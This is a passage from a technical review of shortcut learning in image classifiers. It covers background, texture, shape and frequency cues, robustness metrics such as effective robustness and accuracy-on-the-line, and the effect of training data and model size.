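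$$\text{index} = \frac{\max_{k\ \text{outside}} \Delta_k}{\max_{k\ \text{inside}} \Delta_k}.$$

A value above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box. Watermarks can produce such values. The classes with the highest averages included "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball".

Kang and colleagues compared three versions of the network. One was trained on class labels from the start, while the other two were first trained on unlabelled images, one as a masked autoencoder and the other with a method called DINO. On 26,317 pictures that all three classified correctly, the average index was 0.64 for the supervised network, 0.68 for the masked autoencoder and 0.35 for DINO. All three have the same architecture, so model size cannot explain these differences. On pictures that at least one of the three got wrong, the averages were much closer, at 0.94, 0.84 and 0.83 respectively.

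The index is biased upwards for small objects. If the box covers 20 patches, the maximum over the other 176 will tend to be higher than the maximum inside the box even if influence is random, which raises the ratio. This may partly explain why the supervised network's index rises from 0.51 for the largest boxes to 0.88 for the smallest. The index is also better suited to watermarks than to backgrounds. Removing one patch of a lake leaves the rest visible, so the probability may hardly change even if the network depends on water. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the index on shortcuts known in advance.

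### Learning rate and model size

The learning rate sets how far each training step changes a network's parameters. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that higher rates generally reduce reliance on spurious cues, up to the point where training breaks down. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet-1k with a ResNet-18, heatmaps showed a smaller share of relevance on the background when the rate was higher. Heatmaps are weak evidence that a network depends on the background, but higher rates also improved accuracy on several datasets with planted cues.

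Their explanation is that high learning rates make the network's scores grow quickly early in training, while it still relies on the cue, so its mistakes on the exceptions become very confident. Suppose there is one exception for every 39 ordinary pictures, and every score has a margin of 1, favouring the correct class for the ordinary pictures and the wrong class for the exception. The exception then contributes about 10% of the total cross-entropy loss. If all margins grow to 5, it contributes about 95%, and training pushes the network away from the cue. At a low learning rate, the network can keep the cue and memorise the exceptions.

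Barsbey and colleagues also tested networks of different sizes on coloured digits, where the colour matched the digit in 97.5% of the training pictures. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy across learning rates on test pictures where colour was unrelated to the digit.

| Network | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
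| ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 61.6% | 85.3% |

Comparing the best ResNet-50 with the worst ResNet-18 would make the larger network look 18 points better, while comparing the worst ResNet-50 with the best ResNet-18 would make it look 36 points worse. With the best rate for each, ResNet-18 did better than both larger ResNets, though this is a simple task with one planted cue.

The background tests give little reason to think that more parameters alone make a classifier less dependent on backgrounds. The more accurate networks on ImageNet-9 had smaller background gaps, but they differed in more than size, and three of the more accurate networks in *Corner Cases* depended on backgrounds more than ResNet-50 did. There is stronger evidence that more varied training data reduces this dependence. Training on more pictures of the same nine classes left the gap almost unchanged,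 but training on pictures that broke the link between object and background nearly closed it for large, central objects. The training recipe can also change background use considerably at a fixed model size, so a fair test of size would require tuning the recipe separately for each network.

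## Texture, shape and frequency cues

A shortcut can also rely on a core feature, as when a network recognises elephants only by their skin texture. Such a network does well on photographs but fails on drawings, toys and silhouettes of elephants.

### A cat with elephant skin

Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes a network that was trained on images with one kind of noise and then classified new images with that noise better than people did. It failed completely on images with a slightly different noise, though the two kinds looked practically the same to people. To explain the failure, Robert Geirhos, then a graduate student in Tübingen, and his colleagues asked what even a little noise changes most in an image, and suspected it was texture.

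Psychologists had separately reached a similar idea. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), Baker, Lu and colleagues filled the silhouettes of objects with the surface texture of other objects. Shape somewhat influenced a network's answers for man-made things, but had little or no influence for animals.

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues developed the standard version of this test, the cue-conflict test, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019). A style-transfer program combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example a cat's outline with elephant skin. People and networks then assign the picture to one of 16 everyday categories. "Cat" counts as a shape decision and "elephant" as a texture decision, while the score ignores every other answer:

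$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}.$$

Suppose a network classifies 100 such pictures, naming the shape's category for 24, the texture's category for 56 and some other category for 20. Its shape bias is 24/80, or 30%. A network that named the shape three times, the texture once and something else 96 times would have a shape bias of 75%, although it recognised almost nothing. The score therefore measures how often a network chooses shape over texture when it names either one, and is a poor guide to how well it recognises shapes.

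### From 22% to 87%

| Who or what | Labelled training images | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k, repainted in the styles of artworks | 81% |
| ViT-22B | about 4 billion, then ImageNet-1k | 87% |

The first three results are from the 2019 study. The last is from *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), in which Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues at Google reported the highest shape bias of any network up to then. Most earlier networks scored between 20% and 30%.

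Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues found in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) that several networks trained on much larger collections than ImageNet-1k classified images by shape more often than standard ImageNet networks did, though less often than people. In many cases, more training data also made a network's mistakes more like people's. A considerable difference remained, and networks still made mistakes on the same pictures as other networks more consistently than on the same pictures as people.

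ViT-22B's higher shape bias could come from its size, its training data or both, since it has nearly a thousand times as many parameters as ResNet-50 and learned from about three thousand times as many images. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture and learned from the same photographs, except that one set was repainted, so the repainting must account for the rise in shape bias from 22% to 81%. A network with 25 million parameters can evidently rely more on shape than texture if its training pictures make texture useless. In 2020 Hermann, Chen and Kornblith also found that augmentations such as blurring changed shape bias more than architecture did.

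A higher shape bias does not mean fewer shortcuts of other kinds. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted images relied more on the carton watermark than an ordinary ResNet-50 did.

### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the cue-conflict test is unfair to networks. The style-transfer program spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the image contains much more texture than shape. The transferred "texture" also contains colours and pieces of outline, as when parts of a clock face appear on an aeroplane. The people in the 2019 experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

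Their more basic objection is that a conflict measures preference rather than dependence. A network might follow the texture when the two cues disagree and still recognise the object perfectly well without it. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained:

$$\text{retained accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{cue weakened}}}{A_{\text{original}}}.$$

A filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges weakened texture, and converting the pictures to grey weakened colour. Cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted shape. A 3-by-3 grid destroys the overall arrangement (global shape), while a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up parts such as a head or a wheel (local shape). Twenty people and twelve networks classified versions of the same 800 photographs into 16 categories. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from a list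 of words instead of icons.

| | Parameters (millions) | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 26 | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 26 | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 29 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 30 | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
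| ViT | 87 | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| DeiT | 87 | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 87 | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

With basic training, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after smoothing but only 28% after the finer shuffle. If it recognised objects mainly by texture, it should have lost far more accuracy from smoothing than from shuffling. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mostly on local shape.

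The table also shows how much the training method matters. The two ResNet-50s differ only in training, yet one retained more than twice as much accuracy as the other after the finer shuffle. ViT, DeiT and CLIP are almost identical in size but retained between 64% and 76%. The number of parameters explains little here, because EfficientNet is slightly larger than either ResNet-50 and did worst. The largest model in the table has 88 million parameters, so the comparison does not cover models near the size of ViT-22B, whose shape bias stands out.

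Smoothing seems to do more harm on a harder task. When a ResNet-50 had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it kept on average 62% of its accuracy with texture weakened and 24% with local shape weakened. Local shape mattered more in 88% of the classes, with exceptions such as "zebra", "corn" and "stone wall". But the model still lost more than a third of its accuracy when texture was weakened, which suggests that texture also matters substantially. The comparison with people may have hidden this because most of the 800 photographs the researchers chose were ones that a ResNet-50 already classified with great confidence.

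Shuffled pictures also have straight edges between their pieces, which ordinary photographs don't have, so a network may fail because of these edges rather than the loss of shape. Modern training recipes often cut up or cover parts of the training pictures, so some of the gain from modern training may come from having trained on similar pictures. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The scores also depend on the rule that an answer counted only if the network gave it a probability above 0.5. When the researchers accepted the most probable answer instead, ConvNeXtV2's score for local shape rose from 65% to 75%, about the same as people's.

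Results on other kinds of images suggest that networks learn whichever cue suits the data. ResNet-50s trained on satellite and aerial photographs depended more on texture, which distinguishes a field from a residential area, and those trained on medical images depended more on colour. The texture preference in the cue-conflict test is therefore not a fixed property of convolutional networks. It is also weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seemed in 2019, because a network can prefer texture when it conflicts with shape without needing texture to classify images.

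### When only the outline is left

Shuffling a picture tests whether a network needs the overall shape, but not whether that shape is enough on its own. People retained 97% of their accuracy after the coarse shuffle, so they don't need the arrangement either when the parts are easy to recognise, but they can also identify objects from a silhouette alone.

In further experiments, Baker and colleagues found that networks recognised some silhouettes but no outline drawings or glass figurines. They then rearranged silhouettes to destroy the overall shape while preserving local pieces of contour. Human accuracy dropped to 28%, while the networks' answers did not change. When the researchers made small changes to the contour but kept the overall shape, people still recognised the objects easily, but the networks failed.

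*MindSet* (2024), a collection of test images based on psychology experiments, includes a later variant called "Frankenstein" silhouettes. The upper half of each silhouette is mirrored and lined up with the lower half, so the outline stays continuous but the animal is put together wrongly. People did much worse on these than on ordinary silhouettes, while networks, even those trained to have a shape bias, did about equally well on both. A high score on the cue-conflict test can therefore come from recognising pieces of outline, such as an ear or a paw, so ViT-22B's 87% does not establish that it recognises whole shapes the way people do.

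Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, reports on a September 2026 study in *iScience* that compared more than 200 networks with people. A team led by Biyu He of New York University separately altered the overall shape, internal parts and texture in pictures of objects, including cats, butterflies, cars and corn on the cob. All the networks did worse than people when recognition depended on overall shape alone.

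According to Voss, the paper attributes this shortfall to how networks process images, not to a lack of data or size. The shortfall in all 200 networks is not enough to support that conclusion, because the largest could still have come closest to matching people. Voss gives no scores by model size or amount of training data, so it is unclear whether the gap on this test shrinks with either.

A related experiment suggests that more training data does help. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which 50 people and 1,038 networks identified objects such as bananas and shovels, starting with black-and-white versions broken into fragments. The same group's *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) reported that most networks did barely better than chance on fragmented objects, but those trained on about 5 billion images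 began to approach human performance. Public collections of that size generally have captions instead of class labels, so this is indirect evidence about classifiers.

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that texture bias is built into purely feed-forward convolutional networks and that only new architectures will remove it. The two pairs of ResNet-50s are evidence against this, since the same architecture gave very different results on texture after different training. The argument is more plausible for overall shape. *MindSet* reports that attempts to train networks to use the global arrangement failed, and neither repainting nor a modern training recipe has been shown to fix that.

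A better measure would test overall shape without setting it against texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) proposes one that uses pairs of pictures in which the same pieces are rearranged to depict two different objects. A network scores only if it recognises both, which it cannot do from the pieces alone. Networks with high scores also tended to do well on other tests that require shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that shading, shadows and contours inside the object add to the shape information in its outline, especially from unusual viewpoints.

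### Frequencies that are enough for a class

Texture, shape and colour are categories that people find natural. A search for frequency shortcuts makes no such assumption about what the cue looks like. Any picture of $N \times N$ pixels is a sum of striped wave patterns,

$$x(a,b) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{u,v} F(u,v)\, e^{2\pi i (ua+vb)/N},$$

where $x(a,b)$ is the brightness of a pixel. The numbers $u$ and $v$ set the spacing and direction of the stripes, and $F(u,v)$ is how strongly that pattern, or spatial frequency, is present. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Setting $F(u,v)$ to zero removes a frequency from the picture.

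A network has a frequency shortcut for a class if a small set of frequencies is enough for it to recognise that class. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, searched for such sets by removing one frequency at a time from all test pictures of a class $c$ and recording how much the average loss $L_c$ increased:

$$s_c(u,v) = L_c(\text{without } u,v) - L_c(\text{all frequencies}).$$

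They kept the 5% of frequencies with the highest scores, removed the rest from every test picture, and ran each network on the filtered pictures. The networks were trained on only ten ImageNet classes. The table gives the share of zebra and container ship pictures that each network still classified correctly, and in brackets the share of other pictures that it wrongly put in the same class.

| Network | Zebra | Container ship |
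|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80% (12%) | 54% (19%) |
| ResNet-50 | 16% (5%) | 70% (23%) |
| VGG-16 | 6% (5%) | 70% (42%) |
| ResNet-18 with AutoAugment | 26% (1%) | 18% (6%) |
| ResNet-18 with AugMix | 16% (1%) | 88% (24%) |

If a network wrongly labels 42% of pictures of other things "container ship" when only the container-ship frequencies remain, those frequencies push it towards that answer whatever the picture shows. ResNet-50 depended less than ResNet-18 on the zebra frequencies, but it also had a shortcut for airliners that ResNet-18 lacked. AutoAugment and AugMix, two recipes for altering training pictures at random, both weakened the zebra shortcut, but AugMix strengthened the one for container ships. Training on repainted pictures removed both shortcuts but produced a new one, based on shape, for Siamese cats.

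A zebra's stripes, like an elephant's skin, are part of the animal, but relying on them can still cause errors. One of the networks confidently classified a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra.

### Searching all of ImageNet-1k

Testing frequencies singly is slow and misses sets that work only in combination. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, estimate that the older method would need about 8,500 hours for ImageNet-1k. Their own search takes about 220. It divides the frequencies into large blocks, draws hundreds of random selections containing 60% of the blocks, and keeps the selections that give the lowest loss for each class. It then repeats this with smaller blocks inside the best selections. After six rounds,

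$$0.6^6 \approx 0.047,$$

so about 5% of the frequencies are left. The table shows how many of the 1,000 classes each network still recognised in more than a given share of the test pictures.

| Network | More than 10% | More than 50% | More than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 22 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 33 | 1 |
| ViT-B | 520 | 54 | 1 |
| CCT (a compact transformer) | 781 | 142 | 3 |

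Strong frequency shortcuts are rare, while weak ones affect a third or more of the classes. The search samples sets of frequencies at random and can miss some, so the true numbers may be higher.

Larger networks did not have fewer frequency shortcuts. ResNet-50 had more than ResNet-18, and ViT-B had more than either. CCT had the most by far, although it is much smaller than ViT-B. All four networks were pretrained with different recipes, so these differences do not isolate the effect of size. A better network may also extract more from a picture with some frequencies removed, which would raise its count without making it more dependent on the remaining frequencies when it sees the whole picture.

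A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 compared networks of different sizes trained on the same data. When the pictures kept only about 15% of their frequencies, ResNet-18 still recognised at least 60% of the pictures in six of the ten classes, ResNet-34 in three and ResNet-50 in two. For aeroplanes, however, the share rose with network size, from 71% for ResNet-18 to 99% for ResNet-34 and above 99% for ResNet-50. The larger networks had shortcuts for fewer classes, but at least one of those shortcuts was stronger.

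The only class above 90% in three of the networks was "window screen". ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the ordinary pictures of window screens and 94% of the filtered ones. Wang and colleagues interpret this as heavy reliance on a few frequencies. A simpler explanation may be that a picture reduced to a few striped patterns can itself look like a mesh. The 2025 criterion, unlike the 2023 experiment, does not account for how often the network gives the same answer for filtered pictures of other things.

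### Why a shortcut can help on shifted images

Many distribution shifts preserve the cue that a shortcut relies on. If a network recognises a dugong, a large sea mammal, by its skin texture, adding fog or a little noise to a photograph leaves enough of that texture for the network to use. A cartoon dugong, however, may have no skin texture.

The 2025 study found this pattern across ImageNet-1k. Classes with frequency shortcuts had higher accuracy than the others on ImageNet-v2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as the original, and on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and weather effects. The two groups were about equal on sketches, and the shortcut classes did worse on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions. The lower accuracy on renditions is better evidence that the networks depended on texture than the higher accuracy on photographs. The shortcut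 classes also had higher accuracy on the ordinary test images, so they may just be easier, but easier classes should have kept some of that advantage on renditions.

CCT had over four times as many classes above the 50% threshold as ResNet-50, yet it was more accurate on ImageNet-C, at 57.7% compared with 48.9%. The two networks were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 80.6% for CCT and 80.1% for ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues suggest that CCT learned the frequency cues without giving up other features, so the cues would add to the evidence from the object instead of replacing it.

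In a more direct demonstration from 2023, Wang and colleagues tested their ten-class networks on drawings, toys and other renditions of related objects, counting "container ship" as correct for a fishing vessel and "zebra" as correct for a horse. ResNet-18 was correct for 43% of the fishing vessels, which share the texture of container ships, and for 3% of the horses, which lack stripes. Its average over all ten classes was 37%. The low score for horses proves little, because it is hardly a mistake not to label a horse "zebra". The result for fishing vessels is more troubling, because when test images retain the cue, a network that relies on it can score as if it had learned to recognise the object.

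## Whether better generalisation means fewer shortcuts

Good performance on images that differ from the training images doesn't show that a large classifier uses few shortcuts. It is mostly true that large models do well on such images, but a shortcut fails on them only if they separate the cue from the class. The cue was still present in the images of fishing vessels that a network labelled "container ship".

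### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared more than 3,000 models on pairs of test sets, one from the same source as the training images and one from a shifted distribution. Across 219 ImageNet models, accuracy on ImageNet-V2 rose almost exactly in a straight line with accuracy on the ordinary test set ($R^2 = 0.996$, where 1 is a perfect fit), after a rescaling that stretches the ends of the accuracy range. In similar experiments with CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, length of training or number of training images changed its accuracy on both test sets but left it on the same line as the other models.

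This supports the first premise, because whatever makes a classifier better on ordinary images usually makes it better on shifted ones too. Miller and colleagues also proved that such a line appears in a simple case. Two classes form clouds of points in a space with $d$ dimensions, and a linear classifier separates them. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and it tilts the line between their centres in a random direction. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the normal curve, then

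$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{shifted}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ordinary}}),$$

with an error that shrinks as $d$ grows. For $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$, a classifier with 84% ordinary accuracy gets about 76% on the shifted data, and one with 98% gets about 92%.

The proof depends on the direction being random. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost at right angles to whatever the classifier uses, so the tilt hardly affects its answers. By contrast, a shift that breaks a shortcut changes the feature the classifier uses. Miller and colleagues note that the relationship can become highly irregular if an adversary who knows the models picks the direction. A tidy line therefore suggests that the test set did not single out a cue on which the models differ.

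The exceptions fit this reading. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides, the task is to detect tumours in slides from a hospital that supplied no training images. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. A plausible explanation is that some models had learned the look of particular hospitals' slides, since hospitals stain and scan them differently. With wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, where a new camera means a new background, performance on familiar cameras only loosely predicted performance on new ones for networks trained from scratch ($R^2 = 0.536$), and networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different linear trend.

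### Effective robustness

Since ordinary accuracy explains so much, a fair comparison has to subtract its effect. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that does this. Let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy that ordinary ImageNet models reach when their accuracy on the standard test is $x$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is

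$$\rho(f) = A_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(A_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose model A gets 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B gets 90% and 76%. Suppose also that ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy usually get 68% on the shifted test, and those with 90% usually get 80%. Model A's effective robustness is then $75 - 68 = 7$ points and model B's is $76 - 80 = -4$ points. Model B is slightly better on the shifted images, but its extra accuracy on ordinary images has carried over to them less than usual.

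A model with high effective robustness can still be less accurate than an ordinary one. Adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test with video frames, but they were on average 8.5 points less accurate on it than the same kind of network with ordinary training. A model may also rely on shortcuts less than others do and still have an effective robustness of zero. For example, a network that learns what a puck looks like may improve on both test sets and stay exactly on the line.

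Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models and found that the only thing that improved effective robustness on several natural shifts was training on larger and more varied data. The gains on ImageNet-V2 were small. The largest they list is 2.1 points, for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes. Networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points, and a ResNet-101 trained on Google's JFT-300M did not gain ($-0.2$). Training on fewer images per class, or on fewer classes, lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. This is probably weak evidence against the idea that extra classes such as "bird feeder" weaken shortcuts, because ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection procedure. Its feeders presumably still appear with hummingbirds, so a weaker feeder shortcut would hardly affect the score.

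CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned web images, was the first model to depart from the line by a wide margin. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that its accuracy drops about 6 points on ImageNet-V2, compared with about 12 for most ImageNet models. To find out why, they recovered the original Flickr captions for 463,622 ImageNet pictures and trained one set of networks on the captions and another on the class labels. Both sets followed roughly the same line, so captions alone did not improve robustness.

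Training on different pictures did improve effective robustness. Fang and colleagues pretrained a network on about 15 million other Flickr photographs, using only the images, then fine-tuned it on the 11% whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a network trained on the same photographs with all their captions. The two networks had similar effective robustness, and both had more than models trained on ImageNet. A classifier trained with labels can therefore also benefit from better data, although the experiment does not show which property of the photographs was responsible.

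A model with gains beyond the line can still rely on a particular shortcut. The versions of CLIP that Li and colleagues tested recognised more cartons when the picture had a watermark.

### Which cues a test set removes

How far a high score rules out shortcuts depends on which cues the test images lack. The last two columns of this table are judgements based on how each test set was built, not measurements.

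| Test set | Images | Cues it tends to remove | Cues it tends to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, gathered by the original procedure | Few | Usual backgrounds and companions of the object |
| ObjectNet | Objects from 113 ImageNet classes on random backgrounds, from unusual viewpoints | Backgrounds, usual viewpoints | Texture and colour of the object |
| ImageNet-A | Web photographs from 200 classes that a ResNet-50 misclassified | Cues that led ResNet-50 to the right answer | Cues that ResNet-50 did not use |
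| ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch | Paintings, toys, drawings | Natural texture, photographic surroundings | Pieces of outline |

ObjectNet is the most informative of these about backgrounds, but it leaves 887 of ImageNet's classes untested. Every picture also contains the object, so ObjectNet cannot show whether a network predicts an object when only the cue is present.

ImageNet-A has the same weakness as Spurious ImageNet, since its pictures were chosen using an older network. Taori and colleagues found in 2020 that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. This fast progress is therefore weak evidence that newer models use fewer shortcuts.

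*Stranger Things* (2026) tests reliance on one kind of cue by measuring how much worse models recognise objects without their typical neighbours. With a simple classifier trained on top of a frozen network, the gap was 19.3 points for the first version of DINO, 21.5 for DINOv2 and 23.9 for DINOv3. The gap grew with the amount of pretraining data, which reached about 1.7 billion unlabelled images for DINOv3, though the versions also differ in training method. Retraining only the added classifier on pictures with pasted objects cut DINOv3's gap to between 6.0 and 9.2 points. Most of the gap therefore came from how the classifier used the features, and the rest may come from pretraining.

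### How a shortcut disappears in an average

Even a test that removes the right cue can miss a shortcut, because average accuracy spreads its effect over every class. Suppose a shortcut affects $k$ of $K$ equally common classes. The cue is missing from a share $q$ of their test images, and the model gets a share $s$ of those images wrong for lack of it. Then

$$\text{loss in average accuracy} = \frac{k}{K}\; q\; s.$$

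| Affected classes (of 1,000) | Images without the cue | Errors this causes among them | Loss in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 40% | 0.04 points |
| 50 | 20% | 40% | 0.4 points |
| 230 | 10% | 50% | 1.15 points |

An accuracy of 75% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.43 percentage points. The first shortcut would be too small to detect in the average accuracy, and the second would be about the size of the standard error. The third row uses the number of classes in which Neuhaus and colleagues found harmful features, with invented values for the rest, and even this combination lowers accuracy by only about a point.

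Mistakes in the other direction are even harder to notice. If one test image in 10,000 shows a feeder without a hummingbird, a model that labels every such feeder a hummingbird loses 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, but someone who points the model at a garden feeder all day would see the mistake constantly.

The formula also gives some support to the optimistic view. If a test removes a cue from every image ($q = 1$), accuracy drops by 3 points, and the removal corrects no other answers, then losing the cue spoils about 3% of all answers. Those errors could be spread over all classes or concentrated in 30 classes that fail completely. The watermark results show this kind of concentration, as the largest network trained only on ImageNet-1k lost little accuracy overall but kept a large carton gap.

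### Equal accuracy, different rules

Another problem with the argument is that a model's accuracy doesn't identify the rule it has learned. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They distinguish this from cases where the most accurate model has to use a shortcut because of the data. For example, some doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. If the marks carry information that the picture of the lesion lacks, the most accurate model has to use them. With underspecification, an equally accurate model without the shortcut exists, but nothing in the training procedure favours it.

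To test for this, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the images. They also fine-tuned BiT, a much larger network pretrained on JFT-300M, 30 times from the same starting point. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
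|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every shifted test, which again supports the first premise. But for both networks, copies with nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet differed about 20 times as much on low-contrast images, so pretraining BiT on 300 million images had not determined how it would respond to low contrast.

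This is consistent with accuracy on the line. Miller and colleagues compared models with a wide range of accuracies, while the accuracies of the copies here differ by only a fraction of a point. A trend can be strong over the whole range and still give no useful predictions within such a narrow band.

Two copies of BiT disagreed on 6.4% of ImageNet images and 25.3% of ObjectNet images. For ResNet-50, the figures were 16.0% and 50.9%. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because models that make more errors have more opportunities to disagree. Dividing disagreement by the error rate gives 0.46 on ImageNet and 0.53 on ObjectNet for BiT, and 0.66 and 0.69 for ResNet-50. Most of the extra disagreement on ObjectNet is thus associated with the higher error rate, so the spread on corrupted images is better evidence for underspecification. Neither result identifies a cue, so they show only that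 equally accurate models could rely on different shortcuts.

### When the training set already contains the test

A training set of billions of web images may contain close matches to test pictures that have none in ImageNet's training set. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch pictures in LAION-400M, a version of LAION with about 400 million images, but of only 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP classified about 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, compared with 35% of those without a close match.

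To measure how much this mattered, they used a separate network to score how similar two images are. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every image in the larger collection that was more similar to the sketch than that picture was. No remaining image was then closer to a test sketch than ImageNet's closest match. They removed about 8.3 million of some 200 million images this way, then retrained CLIP from scratch.

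Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet model with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to score about 14%, so close matches accounted for roughly 5 points of a 36-point advantage. On ObjectNet, the same procedure lowered accuracy only from 44.0% to 43.7%, so simple copying does not explain why these models generalise.

But the deletion left many other sketches in place. If the test contains a sketch of a particular dog, the procedure removes similar sketches of dogs but keeps sketches of cats and chairs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions such as sketches. By a cautious count, renditions made up at least 7.9% of the 200 million images (about 16 million), and at least 6.4% remained after an earlier deletion aimed at six test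 sets together. Renditions made up at least 0.4% of ImageNet. When the researchers trained CLIP on 57 million images classified as photographs, it did markedly worse on renditions. They conclude that training on web data creates an "illusion" of generalising to new styles.

The 16 million renditions may teach a network to rely on shape everywhere, in which case the improvement on sketches would carry over to photographs. Or the network may learn one rule for drawings and keep using texture as a shortcut for photographs. A score on ImageNet-Sketch cannot distinguish these two possibilities. *LAION-C* (2025) responds to the same problem with a new out-of-distribution test made for models trained on web-scale data.

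These experiments used captions, but collections such as JFT and the Instagram images also come from the web, and outsiders cannot search them for copies of test images. Such copies do not always raise a score. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, found that 797 ImageNet validation images had exact copies in the training set, all with different labels from the originals. Removing the training copies left ResNet-50's overall accuracy at 76.0% but raised its accuracy on those 797 images from 26.9% to 40.2%.

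### The errors that top models still make

Researchers can look for shortcuts in a model's individual mistakes instead of inferring them from an average. Vasudevan and colleagues did this for ViT-3B, a transformer with 3 billion parameters that Google pretrained on JFT-3B and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. On 20,000 validation images for which experts had listed all acceptable labels, it made 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five researchers reviewed them and judged that in 298 cases the model was right, the answer was unclear or the original label was wrong. They sorted the other 378 by cause, then did the same for Greedy Soups, which is more accurate on ImageNet (90.9%, compared with 89.5% for ViT-3B).

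| Cause of the error | ViT-3B (378 errors) | Greedy Soups (249 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing two similar classes | 64.0% | 69.1% |
| Object outside the 1,000 classes, labelled as a similar class | 14.3% | 10.4% |
| Spurious cue | 13.8% | 12.9% |
| Unusual example of its class | 7.9% | 7.6% |

The two distributions do not differ significantly. Errors attributed to spurious cues fell from 52 to about 32 (from 0.26% to 0.16% of the images), roughly in proportion to other kinds of error. The better model therefore made fewer shortcut errors, but there is no sign that its improvement was specific to shortcuts.

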